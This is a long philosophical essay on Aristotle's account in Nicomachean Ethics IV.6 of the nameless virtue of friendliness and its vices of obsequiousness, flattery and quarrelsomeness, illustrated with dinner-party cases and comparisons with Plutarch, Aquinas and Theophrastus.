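# Aristotle on friendliness, obsequiousness, flattery and quarrelsomeness, and which of them approval-trained AI assistants resemble

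## What is this virtue, and where does it stand in Aristotle's ethics?

Friendliness is the usual English name for a virtue that Aristotle describes in Book IV, chapter 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a short chapter on how people ought to treat one another in ordinary company. Greek had no word for this virtue. A person who has it goes along with the right things and objects to the right things, in the right way. Aristotle places this person between two sorts of people who go wrong. Some praise everything and oppose nothing, because they think they must never cause pain to anyone they meet. Others oppose everything and do not care whom they hurt. He divides those who please too much into the obsequious person, who wants only to be pleasant, and the flatterer, who wants money or what money buys.

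The *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other treatise on character, covers much of the same ground as the *Nicomachean Ethics* and shares three books with it. Most scholars think the *Eudemian* is the earlier work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, though the publisher of Anthony Kenny's *Eudemian Ethics* (2011) presents it as mature thought too. The *Magna Moralia* is a shorter treatise on the same topics. Some scholars regard it as Aristotle's earliest lectures on ethics, while others think someone compiled it from his treatises after his death.

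### What Aristotle means by a virtue

Aristotle wrote the chapter for people who had already followed his general account of virtue in Book II. There he considers three candidates for what kind of thing a virtue is: feelings, such as anger or pity; capacities, which make a person able to have those feelings; and states (*hexeis*, singular *hexis*), which put a person in a good or bad condition with regard to them. He rules out feelings because nobody praises or blames a man simply for being angry, only for being angry in a certain way, and because anger comes without choice, while virtue involves choice. He rules out capacities because people have them by nature, and nobody blames a person merely for being able to feel anger. He concludes that virtues are states. Two colleagues may have the same capacity for irritation and feel it equally when someone interrupts them, but they differ in their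 state if one regularly snaps and the other regularly waits and then answers.

Aristotle thinks people acquire states of character through repeated action, just as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. Whether they become good or bad ones depends on how they practise. So a guest who once praises a bad dinner to get through the evening is not yet obsequious, but probably is after praising every dinner for twenty years. Aristotle uses words like "friendly" and "flatterer" for settled characters, and a single pleasant remark is weak evidence of any of them.

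For Aristotle, a virtue is a state that lies in a mean between too much and too little. He has in view the mean "relative to us", which differs from the arithmetical middle. If ten is many and two is few, six is the arithmetical middle for everybody. But if ten pounds of food are too much for a certain athlete and two pounds too little, his trainer will not automatically order six, which might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Similarly, a page of blunt corrections may be exactly what an experienced writer needs from a colleague but far too much for someone showing a first story to a neighbour. On Aristotle's account, people can still be wrong about the right amount, as a trainer can be about how much Milo should eat.

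The mean is the response a situation calls for, which is not always a moderate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Aristotle's virtuous person will sometimes be very angry, because some situations call for great anger. Similarly, a friendly person may have to object flatly and at once. Someone who agreed with half of everything he heard would not have found the mean, because he would have no principle for deciding when to agree and would be wrong about half the time.

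One objection to the doctrine is that many decisions are not about quantities. A guest who wonders whether to tell his host that a business plan will fail must either speak or keep quiet, and it is hard to see what the middle course would be. The encyclopedia's reply uses the case of a juror, who must find a defendant guilty or not guilty but can still give each consideration the right degree of concern and be neither credulous nor too suspicious. This reply fits friendliness fairly well. The obsequious person gives other people's comfort too much weight and the quarrelsome person gives it none, so the excess and deficiency lie in how much each of them cares about it, even when the decision itself is yes or no.

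Aristotle limits his doctrine of the mean, because some words, such as "theft" and "envy", already imply that the thing is bad. Theft is wrong whoever the victim is and whenever it happens. He says the same of cowardly and unjust acts. By the same reasoning, there is no correct amount of flattery, though there is a correct amount of praise.

For Aristotle, choice (*prohairesis*) is a decision reached by deliberating about how to bring about something one wants. A guest who blurts out that the soup is cold displeases his host without choosing to. Another guest notices that the host is about to serve the same soup to twenty more people, thinks it over, and tells him quietly. The second guest has chosen to cause a small pain, and only chosen conduct shows a person's character. Virtues need choice because the same words can come from clumsiness, malice or good judgement.

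Aristotle calls good judgement of this kind practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to deliberate well about what to do. He includes it in his definition of virtue as a state concerned with choice, lying in the mean relative to us, where reason fixes the mean as a person of practical wisdom would fix it. Suppose a friend asks what you think of a speech he has written. Telling him that the middle section drags may help a week before he gives it, but five minutes before, it can only rattle him. You can't work this out in advance from a rule about honesty or kindness; you have to know what the speech is for and how your friend takes criticism. Aristotle thought that no list of rules could settle every such case. At the start of Book VI he concedes that telling people to follow right reason is correct but uninformative, just as a student can't learn medicine from being told to prescribe whatever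 a medical expert would prescribe.

### The three virtues of social life

In the seventh chapter of Book II Aristotle goes through the virtues one by one, checking each against the pattern of a mean and two extremes. After courage, temperance, money, honour and anger, he comes to three virtues that concern how people deal with one another in words and actions. Truthfulness is about how a person presents himself, where the boaster claims too much and the mock-modest man too little. Wit is about giving amusement, where the buffoon goes too far and the boor falls short. Friendliness covers pleasantness in the rest of life. It has the widest field of the three, because people joke or talk about themselves only some of the time but are agreeable or disagreeable whenever they are in company.

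Terence Irwin, a translator of the *Ethics*, argues that casual company needs virtues of its own because some dealings are too informal for justice or friendship to regulate. In these, a good person needs some firmness against others and some readiness to agree with them. In *Aristotle and the Social Virtues*, Vaccarezza starts from Irwin's view and asks what the parties have in common if they are not friends. She answers that they are fellow citizens, who share an end and so owe one another some goodwill and some truth. This explains why Aristotle cared about the matter, but it fits IV.6 less closely, since the friendly person there behaves well towards strangers, and one of Aristotle's words for them (*othneioi*) can include foreigners.

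The definition in II.7 is brief. In Ross's English, "the man who is pleasant in the right way is friendly", and the man who goes too far is obsequious "if he has no end in view" and a flatterer if he is after his own advantage. The man who falls short is unpleasant in everything. Set out with the Greek words, the scheme looks like this:

| Place in the scheme | Greek word for the person | English | Conduct |
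|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | *duskolos*, *duseris* (δύσκολος, δύσερις) | quarrelsome | opposes everything and does not care about giving pain |
| Mean | *philos* (φίλος), in II.7 only | friendly | pleases and displeases people as he should |
| Excess, with no further aim | *areskos* (ἄρεσκος) | obsequious | praises everything and opposes nothing, in order to be pleasant |
| Excess, for gain | *kolax* (κόλαξ) | flatterer | pleases people to get money or what money buys |

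Aristotle himself gives this virtue two excesses and only one deficiency. He separates the excesses by motive and does not say that either pleases people more. The *Eudemian Ethics* arranges these characters differently and contrasts the obsequious person with a virtue of dignity.

English translators agree on the name "flatterer" but on hardly any of the other characters' names. For *areskos*, from a verb meaning "to please", Ross has "obsequious". D. P. Chase's Victorian translation, which Project Gutenberg issues as *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle*, has "Over-Complaisant". A modern-English edition from Cleveland State University, in its chapter *Friendliness*, offers "too nice" as an alternative to "obsequious", and Irwin prefers "ingratiating". Each choice changes the sense a little. "Obsequious" now suggests someone who grovels to his superiors, while Aristotle's man tries to avoid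 causing pain to anyone he meets. "Ingratiating" suggests someone working to win favour, which brings him close to the flatterer. "Over-complaisant" is nearest to the Greek but is rarely used in speech.

Aristotle uses two Greek words for the quarrelsome person, which has led to several English translations. *Duskolos* means hard to please, and *duseris* contains *eris*, strife. Ross translated the pair as "quarrelsome and surly" in Book II and, where the Greek words appear in the opposite order, as "churlish and contentious" in Book IV. F. H. Peters's translation, first published in 1881, has "cross and contentious". The variety does little harm if the reader remembers that all these words describe one kind of person. But "surly" and "cross" describe a mood, and Aristotle means someone who habitually takes the opposite side.

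### The missing name

In II.7 Aristotle calls the mean *philia*, the ordinary Greek word for friendship, but in IV.6 he says that it has no name and only resembles *philia*. A remark just before the II.7 definition explains the apparent contradiction. Most of these social states have no names, he says, so he will try to make some up to keep the discussion clear and easy to follow. *Philia* in II.7 is therefore a borrowed name, which he drops when he describes the virtue fully in IV.6.

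Aristotle notes that Greek also had no word for a person who is too fearless or for the right attitude to small honours, and no word that quite fitted the right attitude to anger, for which he borrowed "good temper". He finds such states by a short argument, which he spells out for honour (Aristotle, IV.4). People desire honour both more and less than they should, so it must be possible to desire it as one should, and that is the state people praise, whatever they call it. The same argument applies to company. If it is possible to please people too much and too little, it is possible to please them rightly.

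Gottlieb (2009), in *Nameless Virtues*, takes Aristotle's readiness to recognize a virtue without a name as evidence that he was not simply endorsing the moral opinions of fourth-century Greece. That seems right, since he could hardly have taken a virtue from common opinion if people had no word for it. She also holds that the nameless virtues as a group are especially concerned with human relationships and community. This is harder to accept, because justice is as much about other people as any virtue could be, and it has always had a name.

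Aristotle never says why Greek lacked a word for friendliness. Perhaps *philia* was already broad enough to include it. Friedman (2021), in *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue*, notes that *philia* is broader than the English "friendship" and closer to "love" or "affection". A Greek who wanted to praise a pleasant acquaintance may therefore have just said that he behaved like a friend.

In IV.6 Aristotle says that the obsequious and the quarrelsome seem to be opposed to each other because the mean between them has no name. Peters makes the point explicit in his translation by adding "instead of to the mean" in square brackets. Aristotle says something similar about ambition, where the mean is also nameless and the extremes dispute its place as if it were vacant. Courage has a name, so people contrast the coward with the brave man, but in company they tend to see only the two extremes. An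 employee who stops agreeing with everything his manager proposes may find that his colleagues now think him difficult, because they have no word for the middle. Aristotle noticed a similar problem even where the mean has a name, since cowards call the brave man rash and rash men call him a coward. A friendly person can likewise expect to look like a troublemaker to the obsequious and a flatterer to the quarrelsome.

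The virtue most resembles friendship, but Aristotle says it lacks affection. A friendly person who also felt affection would be what people mean by a good friend. Without it, he still takes everything in the right way because of his character, not because he loves or hates the people he is with. He treats strangers and intimates alike in this respect, while allowing for what suits each. He may tell an old friend that his new coat looks bad, for example, but he won't say so to a stranger. Friedman observes that Aristotle makes no use of the three social virtues when he discusses friendship itself in Books VIII and IX, and she infers that he meant to keep casual sociability apart from closer ties. A friend can often let affection settle whether to please or to object, whereas the friendly person decides by what is noble and what is expedient.

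## How does the friendly person decide when to please and when to give pain?

Aristotle first says that the friendly person accepts and objects to the right things in the right way. The Greek verbs are *apodechesthai*, to accept or go along with something, and *duscherainein*, to find it hard to take. This formula would fit any of his virtues, and it doesn't help a guest decide whether to laugh. Some lines later, Aristotle notes that he has spoken only in general terms and adds the standards. The friendly person tries to avoid giving pain, or to add to people's pleasure, guided by what is noble, or fine to do (*to kalon*), and what is expedient, or beneficial (*to sumpheron*).

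English readers can easily miss that the friendly person considers what is expedient. Peters's version of the chapter, *Of agreeableness*, twice has "noble and fitting" where Ross has "honourable" and "expedient". But *sumpheron* is the ordinary Greek word for what is advantageous, and advantage matters here because Aristotle goes on to mention injury as well as disgrace. A friendly person who cared only about what was fitting would have no reason to warn a man who was about to lose his money in a respectable way.

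### Pleasing people comes first

Near the end of the passage, Aristotle says that the friendly person chooses to give pleasure *kath' hauto* and is wary of giving pain. Ross translates the phrase as "for its own sake", which implies that the friendly person values other people's pleasure as an end. Peters translates it as "apart from other considerations", which implies that he pleases people unless he has a reason not to. The Greek literally means "in itself" and can have either meaning. The two readings are reasonably compatible, since someone who wants his neighbours to have a pleasant evening will also need a reason to spoil it. For example, when a neighbour brings out his holiday photographs, the friendly person looks at them and asks about them without first working out whether doing so is noble.

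Aristotle gives no argument in IV.6 that other people's pleasure is worth having. He comes closer to one in Book VIII, on friendship, where he remarks that nobody could put up continuously even with the Good itself if it were painful to him. People can endure a disagreeable companion briefly, but they can't spend their days with one. He is talking about friends there, but the point also applies to IV.6, which likewise concerns people who live together and share in talk and business. A committee or a long journey goes badly if nobody tries to be agreeable.

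Aristotle's verb for giving pleasure is *sunhedunein*, "to join in giving pleasure". The prefix *sun-*, "with", suggests that the pleasure has usually already begun. For example, someone is telling a story or proposing a toast, and the friendly person either adds to the pleasure or holds back. Most of his decisions are therefore about how to respond to what other people say and do, which is probably why Aristotle describes him as accepting and objecting.

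### When he gives pain instead

Aristotle gives three reasons for displeasing someone, and the first concerns the friendly person himself. If joining in a pleasure would be "not noble" or harmful *for him* (*autoi*), the friendly person will object and choose to give pain. The verb for "choose" is related to *prohairesis*, deliberate choice, so he gives pain knowingly and not through bad manners, though pain isn't his goal. *Aristotle, civility, frankness* (2014), a blog post on the chapter, says that causing offence is sometimes right but not worth aiming for in itself. The friendly person accepts the pain as a consequence of refusing to join in, and often the refusal alone causes it.

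Aristotle sets no limit here on how much pain the friendly person may give. That is reasonable where the pleasure is ignoble, because a virtuous person acts for the sake of the noble and can't excuse his part in something shameful by saying that his companions enjoyed it. It is much less reasonable where the pleasure is only harmful. Suppose a widower wants to talk about his wife, and the friendly person will lose an hour's sleep if he stays to listen. That does him a little harm, so on a literal reading he should leave, however much that hurts the widower. Aristotle can hardly mean this, because a few lines later he says that the friendly person follows the consequences, meaning the noble and the expedient, "if these are greater", and the lost sleep matters less than the widower's distress.

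When Aristotle calls a pleasure "not noble", he must mean that it would be discreditable to share, because plenty of small talk is not especially noble and a man who avoided all of it would be poor company.

Aristotle next considers harm to the other person. If something would bring considerable disgrace, or injury, on "the doer" (*toi poiounti*), and opposing it would cause only a small pain, the friendly person will object rather than accept it. Ross has the disgrace fall "on that other", and Peters "on him who is the source of it". The Cleveland State edition, *Friendliness*, has only "great disgrace or injury", so a reader could easily suppose that the friendly person is protecting himself again. The Greek counts against this reading, because "the doer" contrasts with the earlier "for him" and most naturally means the man whose conduct is in question.

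Here Aristotle does specify amounts. The disgrace must be considerable and the pain small. Grammatically, "no small" applies to the disgrace and not to the injury, though presumably a trivial injury would not count. So the friendly person tolerates more in other people's conduct than he would agree to share in. Aristotle doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that in joining in he decides only about his own conduct, while in stopping someone else he is dealing with an adult who has his own judgement and may not want help with small lapses. For example, a guest who corrected every slip of grammar would help each speaker a little but become unbearable.

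Aristotle's remaining reason for giving pain concerns pleasure alone. The friendly person will inflict small pains now for the sake of a great pleasure later. Suppose an amateur singer has chosen a song that is too high for her, and a friend tells her so a week before the concert. She is hurt for an afternoon, then sings it in a lower key and enjoys the applause. Peters begins Aristotle's sentence about this with "And thus", as if it followed from what he had just said about the noble and the expedient, but Ross's "too" is closer to the Greek, in which Aristotle seems to be adding a further point. He doesn't specify whose pleasure he means. Presumably it is the pleasure of the person who suffers the pain, or at least of the company, since someone who hurt people for his own later enjoyment would hardly be friendly.

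| Reason for giving pain | Whose loss or gain | How much pain he may give |
|---|---|---|
| Joining in would be discreditable or harmful | the friendly person's own (*autoi*) | Aristotle states no limit |
| Going along would bring considerable disgrace, or injury | the other person's, "the doer" (*toi poiounti*) | a small pain |
| A great pleasure will follow | Aristotle does not specify; probably the other person's | small pains |

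### One state, different conduct

Aristotle says the friendly person treats strangers and intimates alike, but also expects him to behave differently with people of high standing and ordinary people, with closer and more distant acquaintances, and so on for all other differences, giving each what is fitting (*to prepon*). These claims are consistent if "alike" describes his state of character and "differently" describes his conduct. Similarly, a trainer who gives the wrestler Milo a large dinner and a beginner a small one uses the same skill with both.

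Aristotle does not explain in IV.6 which treatment suits which people, but he gives some examples in IX.2, where he discusses what people owe to different classes of people. He says we should stand up for older people and find them seats. We should honour a father differently from a mother, and neither of them in the way we honour a general. We should allow comrades and brothers freedom of speech and the use of everything we own. He finds it easy enough to compare claims within one class. Comparing them across classes is laborious, but he thinks we should still do it as best we can.

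A difficult phrase in IV.6 says literally that it is not proper to care for intimates and strangers alike, "nor again to pain them". Peters takes this to mean that we need not be as careful to avoid hurting strangers, while Ross takes it to mean that different conditions make it right to hurt each. IX.2 supports Ross's reading, because freedom of speech is due to comrades there, and if comrades may speak freely to one another, then one may sometimes hurt an intimate where one should spare a stranger. For example, a man can tell his brother that he drinks too much, but it would be impertinent to say the same to a stranger on a train who is drinking one can of beer. He should still tell the stranger that his wallet has fallen on the floor.

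A person's high standing seems to affect how others object more than whether they object. A clerk who finds a mistake in the chairman's figures may send him a note after the meeting, but would simply tell a fellow clerk who had made the same mistake. If the clerk kept quiet because the chairman was important, and the chairman then read the wrong figures to the shareholders, the clerk would have spared him a small pain but let him suffer a considerable disgrace. This leaves open whether a virtue should take any notice of rank.

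### A good friend without the affection

The friendly person's even treatment of strangers also distinguishes him from a friend, who acts from affection (*stergein*). Suppose someone points out a bad clause in your lease. A friend does this because he is fond of you, and he may have asked to see the lease for that reason. The friendly person would point out the clause to anyone who showed him the page.

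Aristotle sees both friendship and friendliness as states, but friendliness lacks the attachment to a particular person. In VIII.5 he says that love looks like a feeling and friendship like a state. He explains that one can love lifeless things, but mutual love involves choice, and choice comes from a state.

Friendliness also doesn't have to be returned. In VIII.2 Aristotle requires friends to wish each other well and to know that they do, but a passenger can be friendly to a ticket inspector who ignores him. The best kind of friendship takes time. Aristotle quotes the proverb that men can't know each other until they have "eaten salt together", and adds that a wish for friendship may arise quickly but friendship does not. A friendly character may take years to develop, but someone who has one can be fully friendly to a stranger he meets for five minutes.

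Nobody can have many close friends, partly because friendship takes time. In IX.10 Aristotle says that people who are intimate with everyone seem to be nobody's friend, except as fellow citizens are, and that others call them obsequious. But he allows that a man can be a friend to many as a fellow citizen and be genuinely good rather than obsequious. This description suits the nameless virtue well, though Aristotle does not mention it there. On this account, one way to be obsequious is to offer everyone the closeness that is possible with only a few.

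Goodwill, which Aristotle discusses in IX.5, is nearer to friendliness. We can feel it towards strangers, and without their knowing. But Aristotle thinks it is idle, since a spectator may wish a competitor well without being willing to take any trouble for him. He also thinks it arises from some excellence, such as beauty or courage, that we see in the other person. The friendly person has to act, even if this sometimes causes an awkward silence, and he behaves well towards people in whom he sees nothing to admire.

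The friendly person is not indifferent to the people he deals with, however. He objects to things that will disgrace or injure them, and Aristotle mentions no benefit to him from doing so, so he must care to some extent about how their lives go. Whether a virtue can do without affection is a separate question. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who based much of his ethics on Aristotle's, thought friendliness was a virtue in its own right. In *Of The Friendliness Which Is Called Affability*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that each special kind of good requires a special virtue. The good here is an order among people in which they behave appropriately to one another in words and deeds. He also observes that Aristotle speaks of two kinds of friendship in the *Ethics*, only one of which consists chiefly in affection.

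Friends also have a larger part in correcting each other. If a friend turns out badly but can still reform, Aristotle says in IX.3, one should help his character even more than his property. The friendly person only objects to the remark or plan in front of him, without trying to improve the man who made it. Friedman similarly describes the social virtues as relatively self-contained, whereas the best friendship includes justice and rests on how a good person relates to himself. She is right that friendship demands much more, but friendliness is less self-contained than she suggests. Someone who decides by reference to the noble has to know what is noble, which a man without justice will often get wrong. He also needs courage, since without it he may stay silent even when he judges correctly.

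### Three cases

At dinner a retired dentist says that he once nearly played football for his county. The other guests have heard the story before, and in last year's version he had only had a trial. The friendly person can listen without discredit or harm to himself. The dentist risks a few smiles, which is well short of considerable disgrace, while correcting him in front of his wife would hurt him and wouldn't lead to any great pleasure later. Since none of Aristotle's reasons for giving pain applies, the friendly person does what he would choose to do anyway and asks the dentist what position he played. He needn't claim to be impressed. (Whether letting the story pass is honest enough is a question about truthfulness, which Aristotle treats separately.) But suppose the dentist plans to tell the story next week in a speech to the county football club, where half the audience will know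 that it is false. The speech would bring him considerable disgrace, and a quiet word after dinner would cause him only a small pain, so the friendly person should speak to him then.

In the second case, an acquaintance announces that he is going to lend his savings to a cousin who is opening a restaurant, and he hopes to be congratulated. The friendly person knows that the cousin has already closed two restaurants. He would lose nothing by congratulating him, but the acquaintance may lose everything he has, while expressing doubt would spoil only ten pleasant minutes. This fits Aristotle's condition about injury to the doer almost exactly, so the friendly person objects. Because he doesn't know the man well, he will probably wait until they are alone and ask what happened to the other restaurants, whereas a brother could be much blunter.

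Other facts could change the answer. If the acquaintance sent the money yesterday and can't get it back, an objection would hurt him without preventing any harm. Or he may know about the two restaurants and be lending out of loyalty, prepared to lose the money. In IX.8 Aristotle praises the good man who gives up wealth for his friends and gains nobility in exchange. The loan might then be noble but inexpedient, and in IV.6 Aristotle does not say what the friendly person should do when his two standards conflict. IX.8 suggests that the noble should take priority. The friendly person would still have to find out whether the acquaintance was being generous or just hadn't asked to see the accounts.

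The pain might also be large. If the borrower were the man's son, any doubt about the loan could sound like an accusation against his son. Aristotle's condition covers a large injury and a small pain, and he gives no rule for cases where both are large, but his phrase "if these are greater" implies that the friendly person should compare them. Losing his life savings would usually be worse for the man than even a serious quarrel, but that wouldn't justify the warning if it had almost no chance of changing his mind.

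In the last case, a host imitates the stammer of a guest at the table and looks round for laughs. Laughing would mean joining in a shameful pleasure, so the friendly person refuses to laugh, and on Aristotle's account the host's embarrassment makes no difference. His position as host may affect how the friendly person refuses, but it can't make laughing right. The host is also disgracing himself, and he might stop if a few people don't laugh.

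Aristotle's conditions mention only the friendly person and the doer, not the guest with the stammer. The guest's pain matters only through its bearing on what is noble, since laughing at the imitation is shameful because of what it does to him. Aristotle's account of wit gives the victim a larger role. Johnston, who defends Aristotle's claim that wit is a virtue, argues that the witty person makes jokes that please the person they are about, where other jokes would shame and anger him. By that test the imitation fails even if everyone else at the table enjoys it. The other guests have some responsibility too, because, as *Aristotle, civility, frankness* notes, Aristotle thinks people should listen as well as speak in the right way.

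So the friendly person won't laugh, but he still has to decide what to do instead. The host may deserve a public rebuke, but a rebuke would keep everyone's attention on the stammer longer. The friendly person might do better to keep a straight face, ask the guest about his work, and speak to the host afterwards. If the host starts again, the friendly person will have to object at the table.

Aristotle never says how small a small pain is, or how much disgrace is considerable, and he probably thought that nobody could. In the previous chapter, on anger, he says that it is hard to state in words how far a man must stray before he deserves blame, because "the decision depends on the particular facts and on perception". At a dinner table, perception includes noticing that the dentist's wife has stopped smiling, or that the man with the savings keeps asking for opinions and perhaps wants someone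 to talk him out of it. The conditions are still more useful than the formula Aristotle started with, because they require the friendly person to find out who stands to be hurt and how badly, and they rule out some excuses, such as that everyone else was laughing. Aristotle also says that people do not blame a man who strays only a little from the mean, so a friendly person may now and then correct a date that didn't matter, or smile at a story when he shouldn't have, and still be friendly.

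## What separates the obsequious person from the flatterer?

Near the end of IV.6, Aristotle divides people who please too much by what they want. The obsequious person aims to be pleasant *me dia ti allo*, "not because of anything else". The flatterer pleases people to gain money or what money buys. Aristotle mentions no difference in their behaviour. Both join in other people's pleasures when they shouldn't, and two guests may call the same dull dinner delicious for different reasons.

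Aristotle also sorts other characters by their ends. In V.2 he says that a man who commits adultery for money is unjust rather than self-indulgent, while a man who does it from desire, and loses money by it, is self-indulgent. In IV.7, the chapter after friendliness, he distinguishes people who boast for no further reason from those who boast for reputation and those who boast for money. He adds that choice, not ability, makes someone a boaster. Similarly, the obsequious person and the flatterer may be equally good at paying compliments, but they choose to pay them for different ends.

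### How the obsequious person differs from the friendly one

This division creates a difficulty, because the friendly person also chooses to give pleasure for its own sake (*kath' hauto*). If pleasing people without an ulterior end were a fault, the friendly person would seem to share it. So the obsequious person must go wrong in some other way.

Aristotle uses the same verb, *stochazesthai* ("to aim"), for how the friendly person and the obsequious person try to please others. One difference is that the friendly person also refers (*anapheron*) to the noble and the expedient, and puts them before giving pleasure when they matter more. The obsequious person has no such standard. The friendly person is like someone who enjoys wine for its own sake but refuses a glass because he is driving home, while the obsequious person would drink it without considering whether he is driving.

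The obsequious person also has a mistaken belief. Aristotle says that obsequious people think they *ought* (*dein*) to cause no pain to anyone they meet, so they treat as a duty what the friendly person only strongly prefers. The friendly person is wary of giving pain (*eulaboumenos*) but will give it when there is good reason. An obsequious guest would congratulate a man who is about to lend his savings to a cousin whose two restaurants have failed. Even if the guest had doubts, he would think it wrong to mention them, and he might consider himself unusually kind for keeping quiet.

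His rule works badly even if pain is all that matters, because he counts only the immediate pain that he himself would cause and ignores what the man will suffer when the savings are gone.

The Greek may show a further difference. The friendly person chooses to join in giving pleasure, while the obsequious person aims at *being* pleasant (*hedus einai*), which suggests that he is thinking partly about himself. He might be happy for someone else to tell the man about the restaurants. But I would not rely much on the wording, since in II.7 Aristotle also describes the friendly person as pleasant, only "in the right way".

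About four centuries later Plutarch used a similar idea to separate flatterers from friends in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, 1927 translation). He says that both give pleasure, and that we distinguish them by "referring the pleasure to its end". He compares perfume, which people make for its smell, with a pleasant-smelling medicine, which they make for the cure. In this comparison the obsequious person is closer to the perfume than the flatterer is, because he has no aim beyond being pleasant. The flatterer has a further aim, but it is his own profit rather than the other person's good.

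### Does the flatterer have to want money?

In II.7 Aristotle says only that the flatterer is after his own advantage. In IV.6 he mentions money, but this covers more than cash. In IV.1 he counts as wealth everything whose worth people measure in coin, and in Peters's translation the flatterer seeks profit in money or "money's worth". So a nephew who praises his uncle to get a free room in his house is a flatterer, and so is an employee who praises his manager to get a better-paid job. Plutarch mentions Melanthius, who lived off the tyrant Alexander of Pherae. When people asked Melanthius how Alexander had been killed, he said that the stab had gone through Alexander's ribs and into his own belly, meaning that he had lost his dinners.

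Other gains are harder to express in money. *Flattery vs. Freedom* (Saint-Andre, 2026) quotes a passage from Aristotle's *Politics* that describes the demagogue as a flatterer of the people, and a demagogue may want power much more than money. *Where Philosophy and Rhetoric Meet* (De Temmerman), a study of character types in the ancient Greek novels, gives the example of Cybele, a servant in Heliodorus's novel who praises her mistress's beauty to find out whom her mistress loves. Heliodorus uses the word *kolakeia*, flattery, for this.

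De Temmerman also discusses Theron, a robber in Chariton's novel, who calls his captive Callirhoe his daughter and promises to take her home. He says this to make her easier to sell. The money he wants will come from the buyer, not from Callirhoe, but he still fits the definition in IV.6 because Aristotle doesn't specify who has to pay.

Aristotle probably mentioned money because he was thinking of the most common case, a poor man at a rich man's table. Someone who pleases another person to get a secret or a vote uses that person's pleasure in the same way as someone who wants a dinner, so it would be odd to call only the second a flatterer. But if any advantage counts, it becomes difficult to say who is merely obsequious, because most people who please others get something out of it.

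### Pleasing people to be liked, honoured or left in peace

Suppose three people praise everything they hear, one to be liked, one to be honoured and one to avoid arguments. If we take IV.6 literally, none of them is obsequious, because each has a further aim, and none is a flatterer, because none wants money. On the definition in II.7, all three could be flatterers, since being liked, being honoured and avoiding arguments are all advantages. On a third reading, "ulterior object" means only material gain, so all three are obsequious. Eylon and Heyd's article *Flattery* (2008) comes close to this reading. Its obsequious flatterer wants attention and appreciation in return for his praise, but no material benefit.

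I think the person who wants to be liked is normally obsequious. It is hard to want to be pleasant to people without wanting them to find you pleasant, and in VIII.8 Aristotle says that people enjoy being loved for its own sake. But an estate agent who wants his clients to like him only so that they will sign a contract is a flatterer. A suitor may be neither. Eylon and Heyd distinguish courtship from flattery on the grounds that a lover in some sense believes his own compliments and hopes for love between equals.

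Whether someone who seeks honour is a flatterer depends on whose honour he wants. Aristotle says in VIII.8 that most people enjoy honour from the powerful because they hope to get something from them later. Someone who praises every speech the mayor makes, hoping for an invitation that will be useful one day, is therefore a flatterer even if he hasn't decided what to ask for. But Aristotle thinks that people who want honour from good and knowledgeable judges are trying to confirm their opinion of themselves. Agreeing with everything these judges say is a poor way to get that confirmation, since their approval will then show only that they enjoy agreement.

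Such a person seems to be neither obsequious nor a flatterer. His fault is closer to that of the ambitious man in IV.4, who wants honour too much or from the wrong sources. He would be obsequious if he were content with a respectful nod from anybody. Aristotle could have discussed him in IV.6, just as he discusses boasters in IV.7, where he treats boasting for honour as less blameworthy than boasting for money. He doesn't explain why he left honour out when discussing people who please too much.

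The man who wants to avoid arguments is the hardest to classify. Suppose he agrees with his brother-in-law about politics because he can't bear raised voices. Aristotle's obsequious person wants to spare other people pain, whereas this man wants to spare himself. If he behaves like this with everyone, the difference hardly matters, and it is reasonable to call him obsequious. If his brother-in-law pays his rent, the man may be a flatterer. He is neither if he is in real danger. A lodger who agrees with a violent landlord until he can get away is doing what is expedient, and a friendly person might do the same.

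In New Advent's *Question 115. Flattery*, Aquinas keeps Aristotle's two names but observes that people usually apply "flattery" to everyone who goes too far in pleasing others. This ordinary use of the word avoids the problem of classification but loses the distinction Aristotle was trying to make. Among the motives for flattery, Aquinas lists a mere craving to please, a wish to avoid some evil, and a wish to get something one needs. He treats flattery from any of these motives as a minor sin.

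### The host who lost his money

A retired shipowner reads his dinner guests a bad poem he has written. The merchant who supplies his wine says it moved him, hoping to keep the shipowner's business. A neighbour says the same because the shipowner looks nervous and she hates to see anyone disappointed. If they regularly behave like this, the merchant is a flatterer and the neighbour is obsequious.

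The next year the shipowner loses his money. He sells the house, moves into two rooms over a shop and goes on writing. The neighbour visits him and admires the new poems, but the merchant is always too busy to come. This suggests that we can test for ulterior ends by seeing whether someone stops pleasing people once there is nothing to gain from it. The merchant praised the poem to sell wine, so he no longer has a reason to praise the shipowner's work. The neighbour still does, because the shipowner needs cheering up more than ever.

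Plutarch also says that flatterers leave a man when his fortunes change, as vermin leave a dying body. But he thinks it is useless, and even dangerous, to wait for misfortune to expose them, because a man in trouble needs real friends and has no time to replace the false ones. He compares waiting to learning about poisons by tasting them, and says we should test a friend beforehand, as we test a coin before we need to spend it.

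The test can also give the wrong answer. The merchant may keep visiting because he expects the shipowner to recover, because his other customers will admire his loyalty, or because praising the shipowner has become a habit after so many years. The neighbour may stop, because Aristotle's obsequious people try not to hurt those they *meet*, and she may no longer meet the shipowner now that he has left the street. She would then praise the new owners instead.

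A friendly guest might change his behaviour too. Suppose he had listened politely to the poem and praised its one good line. If the shipowner now wants to spend his last savings on printing five hundred copies, the friendly guest has a good new reason to object. He would become less agreeable just when the dinners stopped, and someone who knew only this might take him for a flatterer.

Even when the test works, it shows only whether someone wanted a gain that is gone. It can't distinguish the neighbour from a friendly person, because neither wants the shipowner's money. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether she objects when she should, for example when he mentions the five hundred copies.

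Plutarch suggests another test, in which a man pretends to change his mind to see whether his companion does the same. If he criticises a friend, a flatterer will claim to have disliked that friend for a long time, and if he later praises the same friend, the flatterer will be delighted with him. Plutarch says he doesn't need a friend who nods whenever he does, because his shadow does it better. This test should expose the merchant, but it would also expose the neighbour, since an obsequious person agrees with both opinions too. It shows whether someone thinks for himself, but not what his motives are.

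A clever flatterer can also pretend to disagree. Plutarch thinks this is his most unscrupulous trick, because people regard frankness as a sign of friendship. The merchant might sternly tell the shipowner that his one serious fault is keeping his poems in a drawer.

### Theophrastus's two portraits

*The Characters of Theophrastus*, by Aristotle's pupil and successor, contains thirty short descriptions of people with various faults, including a Flatterer (*kolax*) and a Complaisant Man (*areskos*, Aristotle's word for the obsequious person).

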